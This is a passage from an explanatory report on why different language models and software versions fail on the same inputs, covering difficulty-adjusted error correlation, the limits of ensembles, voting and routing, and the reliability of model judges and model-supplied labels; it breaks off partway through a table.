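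Now choose two programs independently. On input $x$, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this square. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The squared average is the joint failure rate expected if the models failed independently. The variance is the amount added by differences in difficulty between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

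Suppose a tenth of the inputs each have a 50% chance of making a program fail, and the rest never do. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on $0.1 \times 0.5^2$, or 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent.

The two programs in this example fail independently on any single input. But if one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 5% to 50%. The error correlation is $0.0225/0.0475$, or about 0.47. That is higher than the average of 0.38 that Chen found on MMLU-Pro for language models from different families, even though these two programs share only the task.

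Uneven difficulty can greatly increase the number of programs needed for a reliable majority vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If the failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, achieving that failure rate would take 17 programs.

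### Methods with different hard cases

What is hard for one team may be easy for another that works differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, for instance in different programming languages. If $\theta_1(x)$ and $\theta_2(x)$ are the difficulties of an input under two methods, then

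$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_1\theta_2] = E[\theta_1]\,E[\theta_2] + \text{Cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. Suppose each method has its own hard tenth of the inputs, where its programs fail half the time, and never fails elsewhere. The joint failure rate then depends on how much the two hard tenths overlap:

| Share of method 1's hard inputs that are also hard for method 2 | Both programs fail |
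|---|---|
| All | 2.5% |
| Half | 1.25% |
| A tenth, as expected by chance | 0.25% |
| None | 0% |

Joint failures can therefore be rarer than independence predicts, but this may seldom happen in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. They also report a negative covariance from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but they call that case rather contrived.

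Mixing methods can still help when the covariance is positive. The average of $(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$ can't be below zero, and it follows that

$$E[\theta_1\theta_2] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E[\theta_1^2]+E[\theta_2^2]\bigr)$$

A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the two unmixed pairs do on average. It can still do worse than two programs written using the better method. If method 2's programs failed on 60% of all inputs, a mixed pair would fail together 3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for two programs from method 1.

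### Taking difficulty out of the correlation

The same mathematics applies to language models, with models in place of programs and questions in place of inputs. Error consistency and CAPA correct for the models' accuracies but not for the difficulty of each question, so both can be high even when the models' errors overlap only because some questions are harder than others.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a way to correct for difficulty. It estimates how able each model is and how hard each question is from the same error table. In a common version, the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

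$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i s_j + d_i)$$

Here $s_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier questions, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability. If $a_i$ is 1, the formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| | Easy question ($d = 1$) | Hard question ($d = -1$) |
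|---|---|---|
| Strong model ($s = 1$) | 98% | 50% |
| Weak model ($s = 0$) | 84% | 16% |

To find the residual correlation, researchers subtract each model's predicted chance of a right answer from its actual result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They then correlate these differences, called residuals, between two models. A strong model's residual is −0.50 if it misses the hard question and −0.98 if it misses the easy one. Two strong models both missing the easy question therefore adds almost four times as much to their covariance as both missing the hard one.

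*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this method to the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, which Kim and colleagues had also used in their study. Garg worked on both studies.

Jo and colleagues compared four baselines, or assumptions about how often unrelated models would agree. One came from Kim and colleagues and another from Goel and colleagues. The other two were item response models: one treated all questions as equally hard, and the other let difficulty vary. Correlations between models were mostly strong under the three baselines that ignored difficulty. They were much weaker when difficulty could vary, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

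Fitting a difficulty to each question makes the models' residuals on that question nearly cancel out, which by itself pushes correlations a little below zero. The slightly negative values are therefore not evidence that one model's error makes another's less likely.

Jo and colleagues' last baseline also accounted for tempting wrong answers by fitting a separate difficulty to every answer option. If one wrong option attracts most models, the baseline treats their agreement on it as expected. This may be right if the option would mislead anyone who took the test, but it also hides agreement that comes from a false claim in the models' shared training data.

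### When the models define the difficulty

Estimating difficulty from the models under study is partly circular, because any question they all miss will look hard. Suppose a researcher tests ten copies of one model, and they all miss the same 100 of 1,000 questions. An item response theory model would rate those 100 questions as nearly impossible and the other 900 as very easy. These ratings would predict every result almost perfectly, so no correlation would remain after accounting for difficulty, even though the ten models are identical. If the researcher added 90 unrelated models, most of which answered those 100 questions correctly, the copies' shared failures would stand out.

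Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. When they estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the forests' residuals seemed unrelated. As they added other kinds of model, the correlation among the forests appeared. The same happened on HELM when they started with only OpenAI's models and gradually added other companies' models. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that the models are unrelated, or that they are all too similar for their shared errors to show.

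Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that many of the entries on Hugging Face's leaderboard are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Difficulty estimated from such a leaderboard partly reflects which questions are hard for those base models.

A question's difficulty also changes with its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language versions of the same benchmarks. The rank correlation between question difficulty in one language and another averaged only about 0.5, both for mathematics problems and for MMLU. Researchers therefore cannot measure a question's difficulty once and reuse it for any group of models.

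### Why the baseline is a choice

Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. The idea behind the proof is that a baseline can sort questions by their pattern of right and wrong answers. Three models can produce eight such patterns, so a baseline with eight question types, one for each pattern, could predict every result exactly. No correlation would then remain, even if the three models were copies of each other.

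Practical baselines have the same effect to a lesser degree. When Jo and colleagues described each model by several abilities instead of one, the residual correlations moved closer to zero with each ability they added. An added ability might represent skill at mathematics, which most people would accept as a reason for models to agree, but it might equally represent training on a particular set of websites, which is one of the causes researchers are looking for.

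The data don't determine which of these a baseline should include. Jo and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must decide in advance what kind of agreement counts as expected, justify that choice, and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

Jo and colleagues followed this advice with the two leaderboards, giving each model two abilities. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely tracked overall accuracy. They could not tell whether the models are related only through accuracy and difficulty or are too alike for anything else to show. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that did not match their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. The clusters better matched the models' origins, such as their families and contributors. Jo and colleagues concluded that models on Hugging Face share errors for reasons other than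 difficulty.

Numerical answers provide another test, because they can be too high or too low. If a question is merely hard, unrelated models should miss in both directions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with enormous answers inflated this figure, but methods less sensitive to outliers still gave 0.64 to 0.67.

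Models that always guess moderate numbers would also make similar errors, guessing too low when the true answer is huge and too high when it is tiny. Removing this tendency still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either. Shared difficulty therefore does not fully explain the correlations, but errors were not clearly more alike among models from the same family than among other models. The common cause could be similar training data, or questions that would mislead people in the same direction.

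### Whether the cause matters

A joint error harms users whatever caused it. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". If two models both overlook the same dangerous drug interaction, the patient can be harmed however hard the case was. Correcting for difficulty doesn't remove any joint errors, so a low correlation after the correction is no reason to trust two models that often fail together.

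The cause does matter to an operator who wants fewer joint errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 100 are hard. Every available model misses half of the hard questions and none of the others. An operator compares two possible pairs of models:

| | Questions both miss | Error correlation | Residual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 25 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Models trained on the same data | 45 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

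Replacing one model in the pair trained on the same data with an unrelated model would reduce the joint errors from 45 to 25. If the pair is already unrelated, replacing one model with another unrelated model of the same accuracy would leave about 25. An operator can use the residual correlation to tell which kind of pair they have, and the joint error rate to estimate how much harm to expect from it.

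An operator choosing a second model can estimate difficulty from all the models it could realistically buy, except the pair it is testing and their close relatives. If all these models share a blind spot, the estimate will count it as difficulty. That is correct for choosing a second model, because none of these models would help with the blind spot. But it would be misleading to use the same estimate as evidence that the AI industry has no monoculture.

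Researchers could test people to get a baseline for question difficulty that does not depend on models. But how hard people found a question only weakly predicted models' errors on the Korean exam, so this baseline could leave many shared errors unexplained. Researchers would also have to choose which people to test, since a question that is hard for students may be easy for specialists.

A question that is hard for every available model may still be easy to answer by another method, as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows. For the 25 remaining joint errors, the operator could try a calculator, a database or a specialist, and test whether each one helps using the questions that both models missed.

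## How much is gained by combining several models

An operator with several models, which researchers call an ensemble, can average their numerical answers, take a vote, or try to send each question to the model most likely to get it right. Combining models can correct errors only if their answers differ. A simple formula gives the exact gain from averaging numerical answers.

### What disagreement is worth

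Suppose two models estimate the length of a bridge that is 100 metres long. One answers 90 and the other 106, so their average is 98. The squared errors of the two answers are 100 and 36, or 68 on average, but the squared error of the averaged answer is 4. The difference of 64 comes entirely from the models' disagreement, because both answers are 8 metres from their average and $8^2 = 64$.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved that this holds for any set of answers. They called the disagreement term ambiguity. If $k$ models give the answers $v_1, \dots, v_k$, their average is $\bar v$ and the true value is $y$, then

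$$\underbrace{(\bar v - y)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (v_i - y)^2}_{\text{models' average error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Ambiguity can't be negative, so the squared error of the averaged answer is never larger than the models' average squared error, though it can be larger than the best model's. If the two models had answered 106 and 114, their average of 110 would have a squared error of 100, compared with 36 for the better model. The ambiguity would be only 16, because both models err in the same direction.

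An operator can calculate ambiguity without knowing the true value. The left side of the formula can't be negative either, so the models' average error must be at least as large as their ambiguity. Strong disagreement therefore proves that some answers are badly wrong, but models that agree may all be wrong too. As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a million identical networks provide no more information than one.

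Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the formula to other ways of scoring answers, including the logarithmic score for probabilities. Each score requires its own way of combining the answers. For the logarithmic score, it is a rescaled geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. When they averaged over the training sets the models might have had, they found that

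$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

More diversity helps only if bias and variance stay the same, so Wood and colleagues advise against simply maximising it. In one of their experiments, an ensemble of small networks was more diverse but less accurate than an ensemble of larger networks, because the larger networks were individually much better.

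They also proved that no such formula exists for votes. Suppose three models split two to one on a yes-or-no question. The vote corrects the third model's error if the other two are right, but overrules the only right answer if they are wrong. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether voting helped.

### Why diversity scores predict poorly

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, tested how well ten measures of diversity predict the gain from voting. The measures included error correlation, a version of kappa and the joint error rate. In simulated groups of equally accurate and equally correlated classifiers, every measure predicted the gain with a rank correlation of at least 0.93.

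They then trained 14,700 groups of three classifiers to recognise breast cancer. The measures now correlated less with how much a vote improved on the best member, at only 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value. Contrary to expectation, groups with a higher joint error rate gained slightly more. This may be because weaker groups had more room to improve.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the individual classifiers even when their errors are, on average, slightly negatively correlated. In one constructed example, three classifiers are each right on 18 of 30 items, and the average correlation between their errors is −0.06. All three are never wrong on the same item, but two are wrong on 13 items, so the majority is right on only 17.

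### Condorcet's jury theorem

The hope that a larger panel will be more accurate goes back to a theorem about majority decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right on a yes-or-no question, and the votes are independent. Then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows (keeping it odd to avoid ties). If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and about 97% with 21.

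These figures hold only if errors are independent across the whole set of questions, and uneven difficulty alone can make them correlated. Suppose nine models always answer the same half of the questions correctly, and each has a 40% chance of being right on any of the others. Each model's accuracy is still 70%, and on any one question their errors are independent. But on the hard questions each model is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is right on only 27% of them. The panel's accuracy is 63%, lower than a single model's, and it falls towards 50% as the panel grows.

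If a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as the other votes are split among several wrong answers. This advantage largely disappears when models choose the same wrong answer, as they usually did on the Colombian law questions.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is how many independent models would carry as much information as a panel of correlated ones. To derive it, let $E_j$ be 1 if model $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each $E_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of models has the same error correlation, $\phi$ (phi). The share of the $k$ models that are wrong is the average of the $E_j$, and its variance is

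$$\frac{1}{k^2}\bigl[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\phi\sigma^2\bigr] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl[1 + (k-1)\phi\bigr]$$

For $n$ independent models, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

A panel of nine models counts as nine votes if their errors are independent, but as one if the models are identical. As the panel grows, the effective number of independent votes, $n_{\text{eff}}$, approaches $1/\phi$, where $\phi$ is the average error correlation. A panel with an average correlation of 0.4 is therefore worth at most 2.5 independent votes, however many models it has.

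The formula doesn't explain why the errors are correlated. In the example of the nine models with a 40% chance on hard questions, the error correlation is 0.43 and the effective number of votes is 2.0, although the models share nothing except the questions.

### Nine judges on four tasks

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators often use such panels to judge text, hoping the models will correct one another's errors.

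In the main test, MNLI, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Kohli also used SNLI, a similar test; AlphaNLI, in which models chose the more plausible of two explanations; and RewardBench, in which they chose the better of two chatbot answers.

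| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones on every test, and their combined vote never clearly beat the best judge. On MNLI, removing any one of six of the nine judges would have made the panel more accurate. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

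Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI questions and were wrong on about 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts.

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a demanding test, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Picking one of the nine judges at random for MNLI would give an expected accuracy of about 67.5%, so the panel was still useful for avoiding a bad choice.

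### How much difficulty explains

The prediction of 94% on MNLI already includes a correction for difficulty. Kohli sorted the questions into three bands by how much people disagreed about them and measured how often each judge confused one label with another in each band. The simulation used these rates to draw nine independent votes for each question. This correction accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. With ten bands, it accounted for 13.5%.

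In another check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions in the same difficulty band. This left the judges' error rates and the difficulty of each band unchanged but removed any other link between their errors. The average error correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

Kohli concludes that shared difficulty can't explain the correlation. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, and questions within a band can still vary greatly in difficulty. In the example with hard and easy questions, someone who put them all in one band would predict 90% accuracy for the panel but observe 63%, with no shared cause behind the gap. A residual correlation based on the results of many other models would be a stricter test.

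Kohli also estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three tests with human labels, about twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing labels at random for each question from the hundred available, rather than following individuals through the test. The comparison favours people because their most common label is correct by definition. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct answer, and any model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong.

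Some of the models' shared errors on MNLI are debatable. All nine judges missed the same 51 questions, and 36 of these were among the third of questions on which people disagreed most. For 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the "correct" label. But ambiguous labels can't be the whole explanation, since the effective number of votes was just as low on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a poll. All four tests asked models to choose from two or three options, so the figure of two votes may not apply to tasks such as writing or reviewing code.

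### When every model is wrong

A router is a program that sends each question to one model. A cascade runs a cheap model first, then a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence seems low. Like a vote, both always return an answer that at least one of the models gave, so none of the three methods can be right when every model is wrong. Their accuracy is therefore at most $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ (beta) is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

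The largest possible gain over the best single model is therefore $1-\beta$ minus that model's accuracy. Two methods can exceed this limit because they can produce answers that none of the models gave. One is averaging numerical answers, as when 98, the average of 90 and 106, was a better answer than either. The other is having a model read the others' answers and write a new one.

Researchers can't calculate the all-wrong rate from error correlations between pairs of models. Chen proves this with three models that are each wrong on half the questions. The errors of any two models are independent, so both are wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows three ways the models' errors can be distributed across eight yes-or-no questions under these conditions.

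| | Errors always come in twos | Fully independent | Errors come in ones or threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One model wrong | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Two models wrong | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **All-wrong rate** | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| **Accuracy of a perfect router** | 100% | 87.5% | 75% |
| **Accuracy of a majority vote** | 25% | 50% | 75% |

In all three cases, every error correlation is zero and the effective number of votes is three, yet the accuracy of a majority vote ranges from 25% to 75%. Which case is best also depends on how the operator combines the models. When errors come in twos, a perfect router does best because one model is always right, but a majority vote does worst because the two wrong models outvote the right one. A low all-wrong rate therefore means that combining models could help, but not that a majority vote will.

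### The all-wrong rate of 67 models

Of 330 competition problems from a benchmark called MATH-500, 17 were missed by all 67 of Chen's models, an all-wrong rate of 5.2%. The best model solved 83.6% of the problems, so a perfect router could improve on it by at most 11.2 percentage points. Because there are only 17 all-wrong problems, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

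Chen used a Gaussian copula to test whether pairwise correlations could have predicted this rate. This formula combines the models' error rates and correlations into a prediction for the whole group, assuming that their hidden scores follow a joint bell curve. With the average tetrachoric correlation of 0.78, it predicted that every model would miss the same 2.1% of the problems. With a separate correlation for each pair of models, it predicted 2.3%. The measured rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction (90% confidence interval: 1.7 to 3.4 times).

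The prediction depends heavily on which kind of correlation is put into the copula. With the ordinary error correlation of 0.53, the prediction would have been 0.16%, and the gap would have looked 32 times as large as the prediction. Chen reports mistakenly using the ordinary correlation in an earlier version of the analysis.

A small set of problems that defeat every model would explain the remaining gap. Suppose 5% of problems defeat all models, and each model independently misses a fifth of the rest. For $m$ models, the all-wrong rate is then

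$$\beta = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^m$$

The rate at which all the models are wrong together is 8.8% for two models and 5.0% for ten, and it never falls below 5%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs would predict a rate that approaches zero as the number of models grows. Chen's data fit this pattern, because the copula was accurate for pairs and its error grew with the size of the group. But faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern.

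### How the answer format changes the rate

Chen found almost no questions that every model got wrong on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, in its usual multiple-choice form. At least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions they all answered. Chen then removed the answer options and had 18 models write their own answers, which a panel of five models graded. All 18 were wrong on ten of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. The 11 models that took both versions averaged 66% accuracy with the options and 51% without them.

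The all-wrong rate was above zero under every marking rule, but its size depended on the rule. It was 3.8% when one favourable marker was enough for an answer to count as correct, and 24.1% when all the markers had to agree. The two groups of models overlapped only partly.

Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference between the formats. If 18 models know nothing about a question with four options and each guesses at random, the chance that all are wrong is $0.75^{18}$, or about 0.6%, so at least one model will nearly always appear to know the answer. A router can't benefit from these guesses, because nobody can tell in advance which model will guess correctly. The all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test can therefore make the possible gain from combining models look much larger than it is.

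### Averaging estimates

Averaging doesn't have the same ceiling, but it can't remove an error that all the answers share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this with its 15 small models on 529 Fermi questions, which call for rough numerical estimates. The models gave 2.51 million answers, in teams of 2 to 30 copies of the same model. The paper measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1.

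They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the random scatter of individual answers around it. For the median model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors across questions. If we set the total variance at 1, averaging 30 answers reduces it only to

$$0.906 + \frac{0.094}{30} \approx 0.909$$

A team of 30 was therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. The study's main measure was the average size of the error, with extreme values capped. On this measure, teams of 30 improved on a single answer by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the answers had scattered around the true value instead of around the model's own mistaken average, the improvement would have been 74% to 79%.

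After two rounds of discussion, in which the copies saw one another's answers and could revise their own, disagreement within teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the variance of the shared error had hardly changed. Averaging and discussion together reduced the error by only 2.1%, so an operator who took the new agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. In a separate experiment, copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved about as much as copies that discussed theirs.

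Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, increased disagreement within the teams but changed their error by only about 1%. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of the same models, but the combination didn't clearly beat the best of the five.

None of the 4,928 mixtures tested did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The error of a five-model mixture depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how strongly their errors were correlated (−0.10).

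These results come from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters that were not using extended reasoning, so larger or reasoning models may behave differently. Averaging can work well when a model's answers vary more. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging 30 copies of gpt-oss-20b reduced error by 21.7% compared with a single copy. The median model's error fell by only 2.1% on the same questions.

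### When combining helps

Voting is most likely to help when the models are about equally accurate and make different errors. Three independent models that are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 87% of the time, which is worse than using the best model alone.

Chen took every possible group of three from 15 models and compared the group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on a mixture of easier tests.

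Combining different models did help when Chen selected six models with more similar accuracies, from 74% to 86.5%. Three different models combined beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across all 60 ways that Chen divided the data. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

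Routers could in principle do better than votes, because only one model needs to be right. On the mixture of easier tests, the best of the 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four real routers. The best one achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. Another used GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, and it always chose the model that was best overall. The wording of a question apparently gave little indication of which model would succeed where the best one failed.

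Combining models should help more when someone can check the answers. In Chen's programming test, the best model solved 82.5% of the tasks, and 92.1% were solved by at least one of the 18 models. An operator with good tests for each task could run every model's program and keep one that passes, which would gain up to 9.6 percentage points over the best model without having to predict which model would succeed. Without such tests, the operator has to choose between answers that may all look plausible.

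A cascade can be worthwhile even if it never beats the best model, because it saves money. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the five answers disagreed too much. At the same cost, this was 11.4 points more accurate than passing on questions at random. The cascade depended on the cheap model's errors varying between attempts, since a question it got wrong the same way all five times would not have been passed on.

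## What happens when one model checks another

Operators often have one language model check another, because human reviewers are slower and cost more. The checker may answer the same question, so the operator can compare the two answers, or it may read the first model's answer and judge it. Developers also train models on labels that another model produced. All these methods can let an error through if both models make the same mistake.

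### What agreement can hide

When two models agree on a yes-or-no question, either both are right or both are wrong, and the operator can't tell which without an answer key. Suppose each model gets 10% of the questions wrong:

| Error correlation | Questions on which they agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

Without an answer key, the operator sees only how often the models agree. They agree most often in the last row, where the second model catches none of the first model's errors.

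*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models diagnose why students were struggling in mathematics tutoring conversations. On 100 examples, kappa, calculated here on the diagnoses themselves, was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between a model and the diagnoses that human reviewers had settled on. Someone who saw only the models' answers could have concluded that the classification was reliable.

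A model's agreement with itself can mislead in the same way. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 answered each GPQA question 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, and for 48% of those questions, the most common answer was wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

### Judges without an answer key

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when evaluators use one model's answers as the answer key for other models. They used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge. The judges tended to score less accurate models too high, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and more accurate models too low.

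The two models in the section on overlap, which missed 200 and 300 of 1,000 questions, show why. Both were right on 640 questions and both gave the same wrong answer on 84, so their answers matched on 724. If the more accurate model is the judge, it gives the other a score of 72.4%, although that model's true accuracy is 70%. If the less accurate model is the judge, the score is still 72.4%, but the other model's true accuracy is 80%. A judge that compares answers with its own marks a right answer as wrong whenever it got the question wrong itself.

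The weaker model's score is too high only because it and the judge share so many errors. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, they would give the same answer to 58% of the questions, and the judge would score even the weaker model far too low. Kim and colleagues advise evaluators to test each pairing of judge and model on questions with known answers.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. The answers came from up to 39 models. The researchers used CAPA to measure how similar each of these models was to the judge, based on the multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

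Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models are more similar to a capable judge and also earn higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. When two models were equally accurate, one with a CAPA 0.1 higher with the judge tended to score about 4 to 12 percentage points higher.

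In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had been more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51% against 41%. This example may exaggerate the bias, because multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control for the quality of written answers. When five judges marked the written answers using the answer key, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models did better than their multiple-choice results suggested.

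Goel and colleagues call the effect affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors could produce the same effect without any such preference. A judge is likely to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself, whichever model wrote it.

### Judges that favour their own family

Preference is easier to study with open-ended prompts, where two answers can differ in quality without either being wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgements in which models from four families chose between two answers to such a prompt. No model judged its own answers.

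The obvious test is whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. By that test, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no bias, but the result mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers:

| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
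|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Both judges gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Across all four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

Familiarity may explain much of this family effect. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of a relative's answer as to each token of another family's, and adjusting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%. Judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

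*Play Favorites* (2025) found a bias in only some model families. It controlled for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges still scored models from their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

A strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels can end up more accurate than the model that supplied them, a result known as weak-to-strong generalization. Goel and colleagues tested whether it depends on how different the two models are. They used 12 pairs, each with a weak model of 1 to 3 billion parameters that had already been trained for the task and a strong model of 7 to 9 billion. These were the average results over 15 language tasks:

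| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the weak model's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The strong model gained more on tasks where its errors differed more from the weak model's. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

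The gains may arise because the labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has, or because the weak model has knowledge the strong one lacks. To separate these explanations, Goel and colleagues looked at two groups of questions: those that a strong model trained on correct labels got right and the weak model got wrong, and those where the reverse was true. The strong model trained on the weak model's labels got 71.9% of the first group right, which supports the first explanation. It also got 42.2% of the second group right.

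Goel and colleagues attribute that 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the weak model. Luck may account for some of it, because two training runs of the same model rarely miss exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results for judges and for training are correlations. To show that similarity is the cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

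### False agreement

Gorbett and colleagues studied a simpler kind of check, in which two models separately judge whether the same statement is true. They call it false agreement when both models accept a false statement. The rate of false agreement is the joint error rate over false statements only. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets that included simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews.

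They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They measured the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked if the statement was true, and they used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Their mass-mean probe averages the activity for true statements and for false ones and, roughly speaking, assigns a new statement to whichever average is closer.

Taken at face value, the text outputs gave 30.2% false agreement, largely because many models said yes too readily. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold so that each model's output accepted as many statements as its probe. The formula for the joint error rate then splits false agreement into two parts:

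| | Text outputs | Mass-mean probes |
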